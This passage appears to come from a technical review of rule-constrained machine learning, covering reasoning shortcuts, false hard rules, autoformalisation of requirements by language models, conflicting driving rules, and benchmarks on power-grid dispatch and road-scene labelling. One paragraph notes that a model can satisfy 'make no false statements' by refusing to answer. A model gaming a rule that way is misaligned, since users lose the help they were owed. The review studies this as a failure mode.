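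Each label rules out more wrong mappings when the network processes each object separately. Takemura and colleagues give an example with images of the digits 0 to 3, in which the 0 and the 3 must add up to 3, and so must the 1 and the 2. Eight one-to-one mappings from images to digits satisfy this rule. Labelling the 1 also determines the 2 and leaves two mappings (the paper gives four), and labelling the 0 as well leaves only the correct one. Large pretrained models can supply labels at low cost, but Marconato and colleagues warn that these models get even some basic concepts wrong.

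Training on an additional task can separate concepts that the original task treats alike. If the car's network also trained on ambulance decisions in emergencies, only four of the 27 mappings would fit, and all four recognise pedestrians correctly. They differ only in whether they report a red light when a pedestrian is present, which changes neither vehicle's decision. This requires a new set of labelled decisions, and nobody has a general method for finding tasks that remove all the ambiguity.

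Reconstruction needs no extra labels. A second network has to redraw the input from the reported concepts, so two different scenes cannot share the same report. This rules out calling every digit 0. It also reduces the car's 27 mappings to 6, including the one that swaps pedestrians and red lights. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) shows that, in practice, learned concepts can fit the rules and reproduce the input but still be wrong. The second network also adds computation, and redrawing a street scene is much harder than redrawing a digit.

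Song and Hoehndorf add background knowledge as weighted rules. Each broken rule multiplies the probability of a combination of concepts by e^(−weight), so a weight of 1 cuts it to 37%. They tested this on pairs of digit images for which the training data gave only the sum. A network that sees both images can get the sum right while swapping the two digits. A weighted rule about the digits' order raised the concept score from 0.26, about the same as for the other methods, to 0.50. Accuracy on the sums was about 99% with or without the rule. The gain depended on someone knowing the one fact that resolved the ambiguity, and most of the other rules made little difference.

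If some shortcuts remain, the model can at least indicate which concepts are unreliable. A method called bears trains several networks on the same task with an objective that favors different solutions. One network might represent pedestrians as red lights and another might do the reverse, while all of them represent green lights the same way. Averaging their outputs gives low confidence for pedestrians and red lights and high confidence for green lights. The method requires training 5 to 10 networks instead of one.

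A single network with independent outputs cannot represent this kind of doubt. If it gives "red light" and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5 each, it also implies a 25% chance that neither is present and the car is allowed to go. That raises the loss, so training pushes the network towards certainty in one of the answers, whether right or wrong.

Better confidence estimates do not correct the concepts a model has learned. On Song and Hoehndorf's dashcam images, the bears method with three networks roughly halved the gap between confidence and accuracy, but its concept score was only 0.29. People can still use the estimates to choose which concepts to label, which reduces the labelling effort.

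Researchers have tried four kinds of remedy, including concept labels, on BDD-OIA, the dataset these dashcam images come from. According to Marconato and colleagues, none removed every shortcut.

### When the rule itself is wrong

The rules so far have been true but too weak to determine the concepts. A rule can also be false, and a hard constraint then repeats the error on every input it affects. Suppose an output layer caps a drug at 20 mg, and new research shows that some patients need 30 mg. The model will underdose all of those patients, and retraining it on the new prescriptions cannot help because the layer still cuts the dose to 20 mg. If the research instead shows that the limit should be 10 mg, the model can keep recommending 20 mg with a violation rate of zero. A model that follows an accurate law can also be wrong when the measurements are biased, as with the rain records in river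 forecasting.

Rules can also be incomplete. A car that must always stop at a red light will stay stopped even when a police officer waves it through, no matter how many examples of this are in the training data.

Song and Hoehndorf tested the effect of enforcing a mostly true rule as a hard constraint. The task used three binary digits, and the rule permitted three of their eight combinations, although the data sometimes contained others. Two methods without the rule had average concept scores of about 0.78, compared with 0.52 for the method with the hard rule. The hard rule also made the errors consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.004 across ten runs, compared with at least 0.2 without the rule. Accuracy on the task itself was above 99.8% in every case, so it did not reveal the concept errors.

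With a weighted version of the rule, the score was again 0.78. If a hard rule forbids the true combination, the model cannot predict it, whatever the image shows. A weighted rule only makes the combination less likely, so clear evidence from the image can outweigh it. Song and Hoehndorf proved that a single wrong hard rule can make training break down, whereas small errors in the weights cause only limited changes.

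Weighting rules does not protect against a false rule that favours a shortcut. In a test with a deliberately added false rule, concept accuracy fell as the rule's weight rose. Weighting also turns the rule into a soft constraint.

### Which requirements can be written formally

A dose limit is easy to write as a formula, dose ≤ limit, where the limit may depend on the patient's weight, age and kidney function. A file permission is even easier to write: it lists the folders a program may change, and the operating system checks every attempt. The terms in both rules have an exact meaning when they are checked, although the dose limit also relies on someone having entered the right weight.

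Honesty is much harder to define as a rule. A ban on false statements would require a record of what is true, and it would still allow misleading statements. For example, the owner of a clinic that opened last week could mislead people by truthfully saying that no patient has ever complained. A ban on statements the model does not believe would require a reliable way to identify beliefs inside a network. Harm depends on who uses an answer and for what, since the same facts about a fatal dose can help a nurse or a poisoner.

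People who hope for formal specifications can reply that safety doesn't require a definition of harm, because restricting the means is often enough. A program that cannot write outside one folder cannot delete backups stored elsewhere, even if its training has made it likely to try. Limits on doses, speed, spending and network access can each prevent many accidents, and deliberately strict limits leave a margin for measurement errors. People can also contest a written limit and sometimes prove that a model obeys it, which is harder with a learned harm score because its judgements are hidden in millions of parameters. When a complete proof isn't feasible, Marra and colleagues suggest certifying single components or giving guarantees that hold under stated operating conditions.

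Sceptics can argue that formalising a rule moves the difficulty into defining its terms. In "Never drive towards a person", for example, "person" is in practice the output of a network, which may not match what the rule means by the word. Marra and colleagues accept that a guarantee serves the user only if the specification captures what the user wants and the model's symbols mean what the specification assumes. A model can also satisfy a precise rule without achieving the vaguer aim behind it. It can satisfy "make no false statements" by refusing to answer, much as the digit classifiers satisfied their rule by never reporting a 9. Restricting what a model can do also makes it less useful. An assistant that cannot send email cannot use it to commit fraud, but it also cannot handle anyone's correspondence.

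The disagreement is about how much of the possible harm requires an action that a formal rule can control. Deleting a file or giving an overdose requires a particular action, so the case for formal rules is strong there. With advice, persuasion or computer code, the harm is in the content. A program confined to one folder can still save malicious code there for someone else to run. The evidence on shortcuts supports the sceptics about rules for content, because such rules depend on learned concepts. Researchers still cannot ensure that a network trained on driving decisions learns the right meaning of "pedestrian" or "red light", which are far easier to define than "harm".

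## Writing, running and maintaining the rules

To put a rule into a working system, someone has to state it, define its terms, translate it into a formula, check it against the other rules and test it on data. Belle and colleagues say logical constraints are easy to elicit from people. That seems right for short rules about a fixed list of labels, such as those in ROAD-R, but less so for the safety requirements of a medical device.

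### From a sentence to a tested rule

The 41 labels in ROAD-R name agents (pedestrian, bus), actions (braking, crossing) and locations (junction, pavement). Giunchiglia and colleagues wrote a first list of rules about them by hand. In the final list of 243, 214 rules simply forbid two labels from occurring together. Others link an action to the agents that can perform it. "If something is crossing, it is a pedestrian or a cyclist" becomes

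not Crossing, or Pedestrian, or Cyclist

Rules are easy to translate once their terms are defined, but defining the terms takes care. *PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) includes a sample rule file in which a traffic light always shows exactly one of red, yellow and green. That is false in Britain, where signals show red and amber together just before green. Even the rule "never red and green" depends on what the bounding box around the light contains, because many signals show a green arrow for turning traffic next to a red light.

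The ROAD-R team then deleted every rule that followed from the others, which stops duplicates from counting twice in a training penalty. Finally, they kept only the rules that every labelled box satisfied. This step removes a rule whenever a box violates it, even if the box's label is wrong and the rule is right. For example, "Nothing moves towards the car and away from it at once" is a sound rule, but some boxes carried both labels by mistake. The team dropped the rule instead of correcting the labels, partly to stay compatible with the existing dataset.

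Giunchiglia and colleagues call the effort of writing the rules negligible compared with annotating the 22 videos, each about eight minutes long, but they don't report how many hours they spent on the rules. They say rules can also prevent labelling errors if annotators have them from the start. They don't claim that their list of rules is complete.

Requirements written for people are harder to translate. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026), a language model translated each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine several times, and a solver tested whether the versions were equivalent. For 12 requirements, they were not. For example, translations of a temperature range from 33 to 40°C differed on whether the end points were allowed. The model then reworded the 12 requirements until its translations were equivalent. An engineer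 must still decide whether exactly 40°C is safe, because equivalent translations show only that the new wording is clear.

The solver also checked the rules as a set and found that all of them could hold at once, every condition could occur, and two rules were redundant because they followed from the others. One of the two applied when venous pressure was below its lower limit. Another requirement kept the pressure at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit, so on paper the first rule could never apply. But deleting it could be a serious mistake if one rule describes normal operation and the other describes what to do when something fails. Hall and Eiers therefore treat redundancy as a reason for an engineer to review the rules, not as an error.

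### Rules drafted by language models

Language models can draft formulas quickly, but their errors are easy to miss. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models translate 15 requirements from software documents into a logic for stating what must always or eventually happen. Each model translated each requirement five times. Between 63% and 83% of the formulas were correct, depending on the model.

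The models did worst, at 17%, on a requirement that allowed manual override except under two named conditions. A typical formula meant "if neither condition holds, operators may override", which doesn't forbid the override when one of the conditions holds. The correct formula is "if operators may override, neither condition holds". Generating five candidates raised the chance of getting at least one correct formula to between 87% and 93%, but someone still has to identify it, and both versions look plausible to a person who doesn't read logic.

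*Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* tested language models on writing formulas from descriptions of rules. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, had an average F1 score of 0.786, where 1 means that a formula permits exactly the right outputs. A parser rejected 7.8% of its formulas. The models received a complete list of variables, so they did not have to define any terms. More detailed descriptions of the rules produced better formulas.

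With its best settings, gpt-oss-120b wrote an exactly correct formula for 16 of 18 tasks. For ROAD-R, one of the two exceptions, its formula permitted about as many combinations as the human rules, but not the same ones. When a predictor used this formula in a semantic probabilistic layer, its F1 score fell from 0.31 to 0.22. The faulty formula may not explain the whole drop, because scores on two other tasks fell by 0.08 and 0.09 even though their formulas were exactly correct. Two smaller models produced no usable formula for ROAD-R.

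Specifying a whole system is harder than translating single rules. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 25 open-weight models could write complete specifications in TLA+, a language that Amazon and Microsoft use to check distributed systems. With the best prompting strategy, 8.6% of the specifications passed an automatic check of their behaviour. None passed with the other three strategies, but file-handling errors caused those failures. The study's five commercial models were tested with only one of those three strategies, so their results are little evidence of what stronger models can do.

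Translating a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, then comparing the two formulas, can catch some errors without an expert. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had models translate Texas statutes, including the Transportation Code, this way and used a solver to compare the formulas. Rules that failed the comparison showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as rules that passed. But a model can make the same mistake in both directions, and the survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) still lists checking a formula's meaning as an open challenge.

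### When no output satisfies every rule

*Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes a planner with two rules that conflict. A car must stop at a stop sign, and it must keep to a minimum speed. With v as the speed in metres per second and 5 as an illustrative minimum, the rules are

at a stop sign: v = 0

always: v ≥ 5

A solver that checks only whether both rules can be satisfied together will accept them, because both can be satisfied on an open road. It finds the conflict only if the check also specifies that the car is at a stop sign. An output layer needs a feasible output for every input, so the check has to cover every combination of conditions that can occur together.

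There are several ways to handle the conflict while the car is driving:

- **Priorities.** If the stop-sign rule ranks higher, the planner chooses v = 0 and breaks the minimum-speed rule. The 2022 planner works this way.
- **Relaxation.** The planner lets both rules give way and minimises w × v² + (5 − v)². With w = 1, the answer is 2.5, which breaks both rules. With w = 9, the car rolls past the sign at 0.5 metres per second. Without the squares, any w above 1 gives exactly 0, the same answer as the priority.
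- **Abstaining.** The model returns no answer and passes the case to a person. This can suit a diagnosis that can wait, but a moving car needs a command at once.
- **A fallback controller.** A simpler program, tested separately, takes over and brakes. From 10 metres per second, braking at 5 metres per second squared takes 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres, so it must take over at least that far from the line.

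The best remedy here is to exempt stop signs from the second rule. Some conflicts have no such obvious exception, so some driving researchers use rulebooks, which *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) defines as partially ordered sets of rules, each with a violation score. In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), for example, a car that strays 1 metre into the left lane can have a score of 1 metre on the lane rule.

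*Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) compares two routes by the most important rules they break. In its example, lane keeping and the speed limit have equal priority, so a route whose worst violation score on either rule is 0.1 beats one whose worst is 0.4. Someone therefore has to decide how much speeding is as bad as a given distance over the lane line. Ranking one rule above the other avoids that decision, but then the slightest breach of the higher rule outweighs any breach of the lower one. The order may also have to change with the situation, as *ScenicRules* (2026) illustrates with emergency vehicles.

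Even when rules never conflict, there can be several ways to repair an output that breaks them. The ROAD-R team used a solver that finds the set of label changes with the lowest total penalty, and it took milliseconds at most. Changing as few labels as possible made all six networks slightly less accurate. Setting a higher penalty for changing labels that the network usually gets right avoided this loss.

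### What the software does and what it leaves to the engineer

*Cooper* (Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025) automates multiplier updates for PyTorch, a deep learning framework. The engineer writes a function that returns the ordinary loss and the size of each violation, and chooses the optimisers and step sizes. Cooper then updates the parameters and multipliers, with the augmented Lagrangian and PI control as options. The engineer still has to set the limits and find out whether any model can meet them. The developers recommend using a specialised algorithm instead wherever one exists for the problem.

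PiShield builds an output layer from the number of outputs and a text file with one logical rule or linear inequality per line. The layer can be part of the network during training or correct the outputs of a trained model. The engineer is still responsible for what the rules mean. Because the file refers to outputs by position, reordering a model's outputs without updating the file would make the layer apply rules to the wrong outputs, with no error message.

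In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) observe that engineers usually write the same requirement three times, as a training loss, as a question for a verifier, and as a statement for a proof assistant (a program that checks mathematical proofs). Only informal judgement ensures that the three versions agree. Their tool, also called Vehicle, generates all three from one specification written in ordinary units such as metres, and converts these to the scaled numbers that the network uses. The verifier accepts only linear constraints. Daggitt and colleagues also say that the tool does not easily apply to language or images, where nobody can write down clear criteria for a correct answer.

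### Why rules can run slowly on graphics processors

Graphics processors are fastest when they use each number many times after fetching it from memory. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes about 2 billion operations on 2 million numbers, while multiplying two lists of a million numbers item by item takes only 1 million operations on the same amount of data. In the second case, the processor spends most of its time waiting for data from memory.

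Wan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CogSys*, measured the running time of NVSA, a system that solves visual puzzles. Its symbolic part took 87% of the time but did only 19% of the arithmetic, so an average symbolic operation took almost 30 times as long as a neural one. Among the typical operations they measured, matrix multiplication used 95% of the processor's computing capacity and 15% of its memory bandwidth, while a symbolic operation used 3% of the capacity and 91% of the bandwidth. The symbolic part also had to wait for the neural network's result, but even an infinitely fast neural network would have shortened the total time by only 13%.

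The 87% does not apply to the methods described here, because NVSA is a symbolic reasoner rather than a constraint layer. Numerical layers such as Πnet suit graphics processors because they consist largely of matrix multiplication and clipping. Compiled logical circuits suit graphics processors only after a program such as KLay has arranged the circuits in layers. Solvers that search for a repair suit them poorly, because the sequence of steps differs for each input.

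### Changing a rule

The work needed to change a rule depends on where the rule sits:

| Method | What a new rule requires |
|---|---|
| Penalty or multiplier | Further training and a new test of the violation rate |
| Monotonic or conserving architecture | Usually a new design, trained from the start |
| Numerical output layer | New coefficients or limits |
| Logical output layer | A new rule file and, for compiled layers, recompilation |
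| Formal verification | A new proof, and retraining if the proof fails |
| Shield | A new shield, computed from the model of the environment |
| Mask on generated text | A new grammar or schema |

Recompiling can take from moments to many hours, as the Warcraft maps showed. Because Pranger and Könighofer compute the shield separately from the agent, a new safety rule can be added without changing the agent. The agent may still do badly if the new shield blocks actions it relies on.

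Tightening a limit is easier than loosening it. With the output layer that caps a dose at 20 mg, lowering the cap to 10 mg takes effect at once, but raising it to 30 mg is riskier. During training, the layer reduced every raw output above 20 mg to 20 mg, so the network never learned to distinguish a patient who needs 25 mg from one who needs 30 mg. It needs retraining on the new prescriptions before anyone relies on its higher doses.

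A change to the network can also invalidate an old proof. Vehicle stores a digital fingerprint of the network it verified, and the proof assistant rejects the proof if the network file has changed. Rules need updating even when the model stays the same, because laws, equipment and medical advice change. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) lists manual rule-writing and expert maintenance as common limitations of systems that reason about government decisions.

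### What regulators ask for

The main European rules, set out in the EU AI Act, require providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout the system's life, test against measures and thresholds set in advance, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The systems must also be suitably accurate and robust. The rules do not require constraint layers or formal proofs, but the Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, and a fallback controller fits that description.

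EU medical device law requires manufacturers to reduce risks first through safe design, then through protective measures such as alarms, and only then through warnings to users. A built-in dose limit therefore ranks above a warning in the manual. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers submit a plan that describes future changes to an AI device and how they will test those changes. Changes that follow an authorised plan do not need a new application, which helps if a team expects to revise its limits.

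In its guidance on machine learning in aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to define the conditions in which a system will operate, show that the training data cover them, and provide evidence that the model behaves stably under them. Formal methods are one possible source of that evidence.

Developers often combine such evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use. A constraint guarantee can support one step of the argument. Daggitt and colleagues give a small example in which a neural network steers a car along a road 6 metres wide in a crosswind. The network receives the current and previous sensor readings of the car's distance from the centre line. The verifier proves that, for all readings within 3.25 metres of the centre, the steering output stays within 1.25 of

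previous reading − 2 × current reading

Substituting this into the model of the car's motion gives the next distance from the centre:

change in wind − 2 × current sensor error + previous sensor error + steering deviation

If the wind changes by at most 1 per step and the sensor is wrong by at most 0.25 metres, the distance is less than 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 3 metres, so the car stays on the road.

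The verifier proves only the 1.25 figure. The limits on wind and sensor error need separate evidence from weather records and sensor tests. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.3 metres, the total rises to 3.15 metres and the argument fails, even though the network still satisfies its constraint for every input. The proof also does not cover rounding in the network's arithmetic, which Daggitt and colleagues describe as an open problem.

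## Evidence from power grids, road traffic and medicine

A guarantee that a model obeys its rules doesn't show that the model has become more reliable. That takes measurements.

### What would count as evidence

Constraints could make a model more reliable in several measurable ways:

- The model breaks its rules less often. A hard constraint achieves this by design, so a violation rate of zero confirms only that the software works.
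- Its predictions stay as accurate, or its decisions as cheap, as they were without the constraint.
- It copes better with inputs unlike its training data.
- It causes fewer failures in use.

Each comparison also needs a strong baseline. The most informative one is an ordinary model followed by a simple repair step. If that does equally well, the rule didn't need to be part of training. If a conventional program can already solve the task, the comparison should include it too.

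### Optimal power flow

Researchers have often tested constrained machine learning on power grids because engineers can write down a grid's constraints exactly. Optimal power flow is the problem of choosing the cheapest generator outputs that meet demand without overloading a line or moving a voltage outside its limits. *Graph Machine Learning* (2026) points out that, unlike a demand forecast, a solution to this problem has to be feasible as well as accurate.

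The difficulty comes from alternating current. The power on a line depends on the voltages V₁ and V₂ at its ends and on the angle θ by which one voltage wave leads the other. For a line without resistance,

flow = V₁ × V₂ × sin θ / X

where X is a property of the line. Take X = 0.1, voltages at their nominal value of 1, an angle of 0.3 radians and a power unit of 100 megawatts. The flow is 296 megawatts. If both voltages drop by 5%, it falls to 267.

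The DC model, a common simplification, fixes every voltage at 1 and replaces sin θ with θ, which gives 300 megawatts in both cases. This makes the network equations linear, so a projection layer can enforce them. The full AC equations are non-convex, and finding the best solution to them is strongly NP-hard. They also include reactive power, measured in megavars, which delivers no net energy but affects voltages.

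### Penalties, multipliers and repair on the same grids

*ML-OPF-Bench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) compares a range of methods trained on the same 10,000 solved cases for grids with 30, 118 and 300 buses (points where lines, generators or customers connect). The table gives results for 300 buses. The violation score is the sum of the largest violation of each kind of limit, averaged over the test cases, so it is useful only for comparisons within a column. Extra cost is relative to a conventional solver's solution.

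| Method | DC violation | DC extra cost | DC time | AC violation | AC extra cost | AC time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.49 | −0.003% | 0.1 ms | 0.57 | −0.03% | 27 ms |
| Ordinary network | 0.99 | −0.15% | 0.5 ms | 0.45 | 0.70% | 18 ms |
| Network with fixed penalties | 0.55 | 0.02% | 0.5 ms | 0.69 | 1.01% | 18 ms |
| Network with multipliers | 0.19 | 0.93% | 0.5 ms | 2.69 | 0.03% | 19 ms |
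| Ordinary network, then reactive-power correction | – | – | – | 0.31 | 0.29% | 37 ms |
| Penalty network, then projection (DC) or solver (AC) | 0.00 | 0.56% | 11 ms | 0.07 | 0.12% | 1,553 ms |

Penalties and multipliers reduced violations in the DC model but increased them under the AC equations. Liu and colleagues did not tune each method exhaustively, so better settings might change these results. The negative costs are not evidence of better performance, because a plan that breaks the limits can be cheaper than any permitted one.

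The simple correction holds a generator's reactive power at its limit and recalculates the flows. On the 300-bus grid, an ordinary neural network with this correction had fewer violations than any network trained with penalties or multipliers. On the 30-bus grid, however, the correction raised the violation score from 0.006 to 0.45.

The low AC violations in the last row come from a conventional solver. All 1,000 test cases failed the initial check and went to the solver, which failed to find a solution in 108. Liu and colleagues did not run the ordinary network's outputs through the same projection or solver, so the results don't show whether the penalty helped.

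The 118-bus models were also tested on a heavily loaded grid with operating limits different from those in training. The ordinary network's prediction error under the AC equations rose from 0.3% to 87%. Networks trained with penalties or multipliers had violations about as large as the ordinary network's. Only projection and the solver kept violations low, but they had the advantage of receiving the new limits, while the trained networks still reflected the old ones.

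More training data did not solve the problem either. It made predictions more accurate, but reactive-power violations fell more slowly than the prediction error.

### Fast dispatch on grids with up to 30,000 buses

In the United States, grid operators solve a linear dispatch problem every five minutes. *Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) reports results for a repair layer built for this problem. The layer moves every generator the same fraction of the way towards its lower or upper limit so that supply matches demand. If the neural network outputs 50, 40 and 25 megawatts for a demand of 100 and each generator can go down to zero, the layer multiplies all three by 100/115, which gives 43.5, 34.8 and 21.7. This keeps every generator within its limits and needs no iterations. A second layer then adjusts generation to keep enough capacity in reserve.

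The table shows average extra cost over the optimum, including charges for any imbalance or shortage of reserve. None of these networks needed solved examples for training.

| Method | 300 buses | 9,241 buses | 30,000 buses | Time for 256 cases, 30,000 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 45.6% | 44.7% | 93.9% | 10 ms |
| DeepOPF (completion) | 2.8% | 42.1% | 9.5% | 10 ms |
| DC3 | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 436 ms |
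| Repair layers | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 12 ms |

The commercial solver Gurobi took 4.7 seconds to solve a single case on the largest grid, running on one processor thread, while the neural networks ran on a graphics processor. DC3 balanced supply and demand in only 62% of cases on the largest grid and 25% on the 9,241-bus grid, although the remaining imbalances were small.

The ordinary network is a weak baseline here because its plans incur a large penalty for every imbalance. Van Hentenryck describes a stronger alternative, which adds a repair layer only after training, but the comparison omits it. The comparison also tested the LOOP method on a version of the problem without reserves. LOOP's plans were always feasible, but they cost 32% to 53% more than the optimum.

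In these tests, a "feasible" solution can still exceed the limits on power lines. The layers guarantee power balance and reserves, but the line limits are soft constraints, with a high penalty for exceeding them. American grid operators treat line limits the same way in their own software.

A harder version of the problem requires a plan that still works if any single generator or line fails. Van Hentenryck compares a fixed penalty with multipliers that a second neural network predicts for each case. Both methods used the same repair layer and left practically no imbalance after a generator failure. Across five grids, plans cost 0.2% to 2.0% more than the optimum with the predicted multipliers and 0.5% to 5.0% more with the fixed penalty. On the largest grid, with 6,515 buses, a specialised conventional algorithm took more than two and a half hours on average, while the neural network took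 about 10 milliseconds.

In a simulation of risks over the next 24 hours, the repair layers eliminated false alarms by guaranteeing exact balance. Networks without this guarantee repeatedly showed imbalances that were absent from the solver's results. Each scenario requires 288 dispatch calculations, which take about 15 minutes with a solver and 5 seconds with the network and its repair layers.

### The AC equations at realistic size

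In 2021, DC3's developers tested it on the AC power flow equations for a grid with 57 buses. Its plans cost little more than the optimum, and it ran about ten times as fast as a conventional solver. *Only Project Once* (2026) still uses a 57-bus grid, with 114 equations and 462 inequalities. It reports that DC3 takes longer to train than the paper's own method because DC3 repeats its correction steps.

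DC3's early success did not carry over to a much larger grid. Chen, Knueven and Jones (2026), in *A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF*, tested it on a 9,241-bus model of the European grid. DC3 starts from random parameters, and its first outputs were so far from any workable state that the power-flow calculation failed and training could not continue. Training still failed after preliminary training on DC solutions, and worked only when the preliminary training also used voltages from solved AC cases.

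Their own network learns to correct a DC solution. During training, the conventional solver Ipopt finds a nearby low-cost plan that satisfies all the AC equations and limits, and the loss is the distance to that plan. After training, an engineer can keep the solver or replace it with a faster power-flow calculation, which satisfies the equations but not necessarily the limits.

| Method | Extra cost | Average of the largest violations | Time per case |
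|---|---|---|---|
| Ipopt alone | – | None | 8 s |
| Network with solver | 0.07% | None | 5 s |
| Network with power-flow calculation | 0.60% | 66 megavars | 0.2 s |
| DC3, first trained with AC voltages | 0.54% | 335 megawatts and 154 megavars | 0.2 s |

Strict feasibility therefore reduced the speed advantage from a factor of 40 to 1.6. Chen and colleagues report that the faster version violates limits by about 0.01 megawatts or megavars on average. Because that average includes every limit in the grid, most of which are met, it does not reveal the violation of 66 megavars at the worst generator.

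They also tested unfamiliar inputs by removing single lines from the grid, and violations hardly changed. But they left out 11% to 13% of the line failures because the DC problem had no solution or the power-flow calculation was numerically unstable, and those may be the cases in which an operator most needs help.

Results were similar for the distribution networks that deliver power to customers. *Scalable Self-Supervised Learning for Multiphase AC-OPF in Distribution Systems with Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) reports that training with a plain penalty failed on every network tested. Methods that ran a power-flow solver during training succeeded on networks with up to 8,500 nodes. The best of them also had lower violations, costs and running times than a linear approximation, a stronger baseline than an untreated network.

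### A large pretrained grid model

Microsoft's GridSFM is a network with about 15 million parameters, trained on many grids. *Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Kemabonta, Ombuki and Abdelnour, 2026) tested it on two artificial grids, one with 2,000 buses modelled on Texas and one with 500 buses modelled on South Carolina. After fine-tuning on 100 solved Texas cases, its costs typically differed from the solver's by 0.44%. But at the worst bus, supply and demand typically differed by 89 megawatts, and 24% of cases had at least one overloaded line. On the South Carolina grid, every case had an overloaded line, with or without fine-tuning.

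That last figure exaggerates the danger because it counts any overload above 0.1%. By this standard, even a conventional solver overloaded lines in 98.8% of the South Carolina cases. The number of overloaded lines is more informative, and the model fine-tuned on 1,000 cases typically overloaded 32.

An infeasible prediction may still be a good starting point for a solver. The table shows Ipopt's speedup from each starting point, relative to its usual one. The speedups don't account for the time taken to produce the starting point.

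| Starting point | South Carolina | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| GridSFM without fine-tuning | 0.26 | 1.22 |
| GridSFM fine-tuned on 1,000 cases | 1.55 | 1.12 |
| DC solution | 1.48 | 1.17 |
| Ipopt's own final answer | 1.49 | 1.17 |

The DC solution, which needs no machine learning, helped about as much as the fine-tuned network. Even starting from the correct answer saved at most a third of the time, so more accurate predictions would probably not speed up this solver much further. The fine-tuned network's gain on the Texas grid was not statistically significant.

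*Learning Interior Point Method Central Path Projection for Optimal Power Flow* (2025) uses learning to skip some of the solver's steps. A final solver step then checks that the result is feasible. The method shortened running times on grids with up to 2,869 buses.

### Whether any method guarantees the AC equations

None of the methods described here guarantees a plan that satisfies the AC equations and all the limits for every input. Methods that include a solver come closest, but the solver can fail. In the tests by Kemabonta and colleagues, Ipopt found no solution in 2 of 500 Texas cases and 12 of 500 South Carolina cases. Some of those cases may have had no solution, but a failed run doesn't prove that. An operator can still check each finished plan and reject it if it breaks a limit.

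Formal verification can put an upper bound on how badly a neural network could violate a constraint. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) trained networks to reduce these bounds on grids with 57 to 793 buses. They write that they verified all operational constraints for the first time, meaning that they computed a bound on the worst violation of each one. Most of those bounds were above zero, so they did not rule out violations.

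In one of the two designs compared, a neural network chooses generator settings and a separate program calculates the state of the grid. Training on provable bounds reduced the worst possible violation of generator power limits by at least 55%. It also reduced the worst possible violation of generator voltage limits to at most 10% of nominal voltage, which is still large because the tests on the Texas and South Carolina grids allow voltages to vary by only 10% in either direction. The proof doesn't cover line flows, because the verifier cannot analyse the separate program.

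In the other design, the network predicts the voltage at every bus. The verifier can then check every kind of limit, but the predicted voltages may not deliver exactly the power that customers demand.

The first design was 40 to 140 times as fast as PyPower, a conventional solver written in Python, and the second was at least 6,780 times as fast. The speedups would be smaller against a faster solver. In the Texas tests, a related Python solver took six times as long as the fastest conventional one.

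Liu, Chen, Kemabonta, Giraud and Van Hentenryck all report results on test grids with generated demand. They measure violations, cost, speed and, in some cases, performance under unfamiliar conditions, but not failures in a working control room.

### Rules for road scenes

ROAD-R allows a cleaner comparison than most grid studies because it includes an ordinary detector whose outputs are corrected afterwards. Giunchiglia and colleagues trained their six networks with and without rule penalties, then corrected some of the outputs with a solver that changes labels.

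They scored detection by mean average precision, which is 100 for a perfect detector. A detected box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box by a minimum amount. The table gives averages over the six networks.

| Treatment | Score at 50% overlap | Score at 75% overlap | All rules hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 15.3 | No |
| Penalty, Gödel logic | 29.6 | 15.3 | No |
| Penalty, product logic | 29.8 | 15.6 | No |
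| Penalty, Łukasiewicz logic | 30.3 | 15.5 | No |
| Repair with fewest label changes | 29.3 | 15.2 | Yes |
| Repair that protects reliable labels | 29.6 | 15.3 | Yes |
| Łukasiewicz penalty and protective repair | 30.4 | 15.6 | Yes |

The protective repair removed every violation without lowering accuracy. Some of the penalties raised accuracy slightly, but none significantly reduced the number of predictions that broke a rule. A team that only needs compliance could therefore use the repair without changing how it trains the model.

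Even the small gain in accuracy is uncertain. Giunchiglia and colleagues tried three penalty weights and nine thresholds and reported the best result for each method, while the untreated networks had no such settings to tune. One of the six networks did slightly worse with the Łukasiewicz penalty than without it at both overlap levels.

More than 90% of untreated predictions broke a rule, but many of these violations were probably missing labels. Two of the rules require labels to be present: every box must have an agent, and every agent except a traffic light must have a location. A prediction with no labels breaks exactly these two. The networks broke about two rules per prediction, and the share of predictions with a violation reached 99% when labels needed a probability above 0.9. Missing labels are less alarming than labelling a light both red and green, although all six networks did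 that too.

A follow-up, *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024), reduced the memory that such penalties need on a graphics processor. In its experiments, the penalties helped most when labelled examples were scarce, as in the early experiments with semantic loss.

These studies measured how accurately models labeled recorded video, so they don't show whether a car would drive more safely. The dashcam experiments on reasoning shortcuts, where all the methods were about equally accurate at choosing whether to stop or go, came closer to testing driving decisions.

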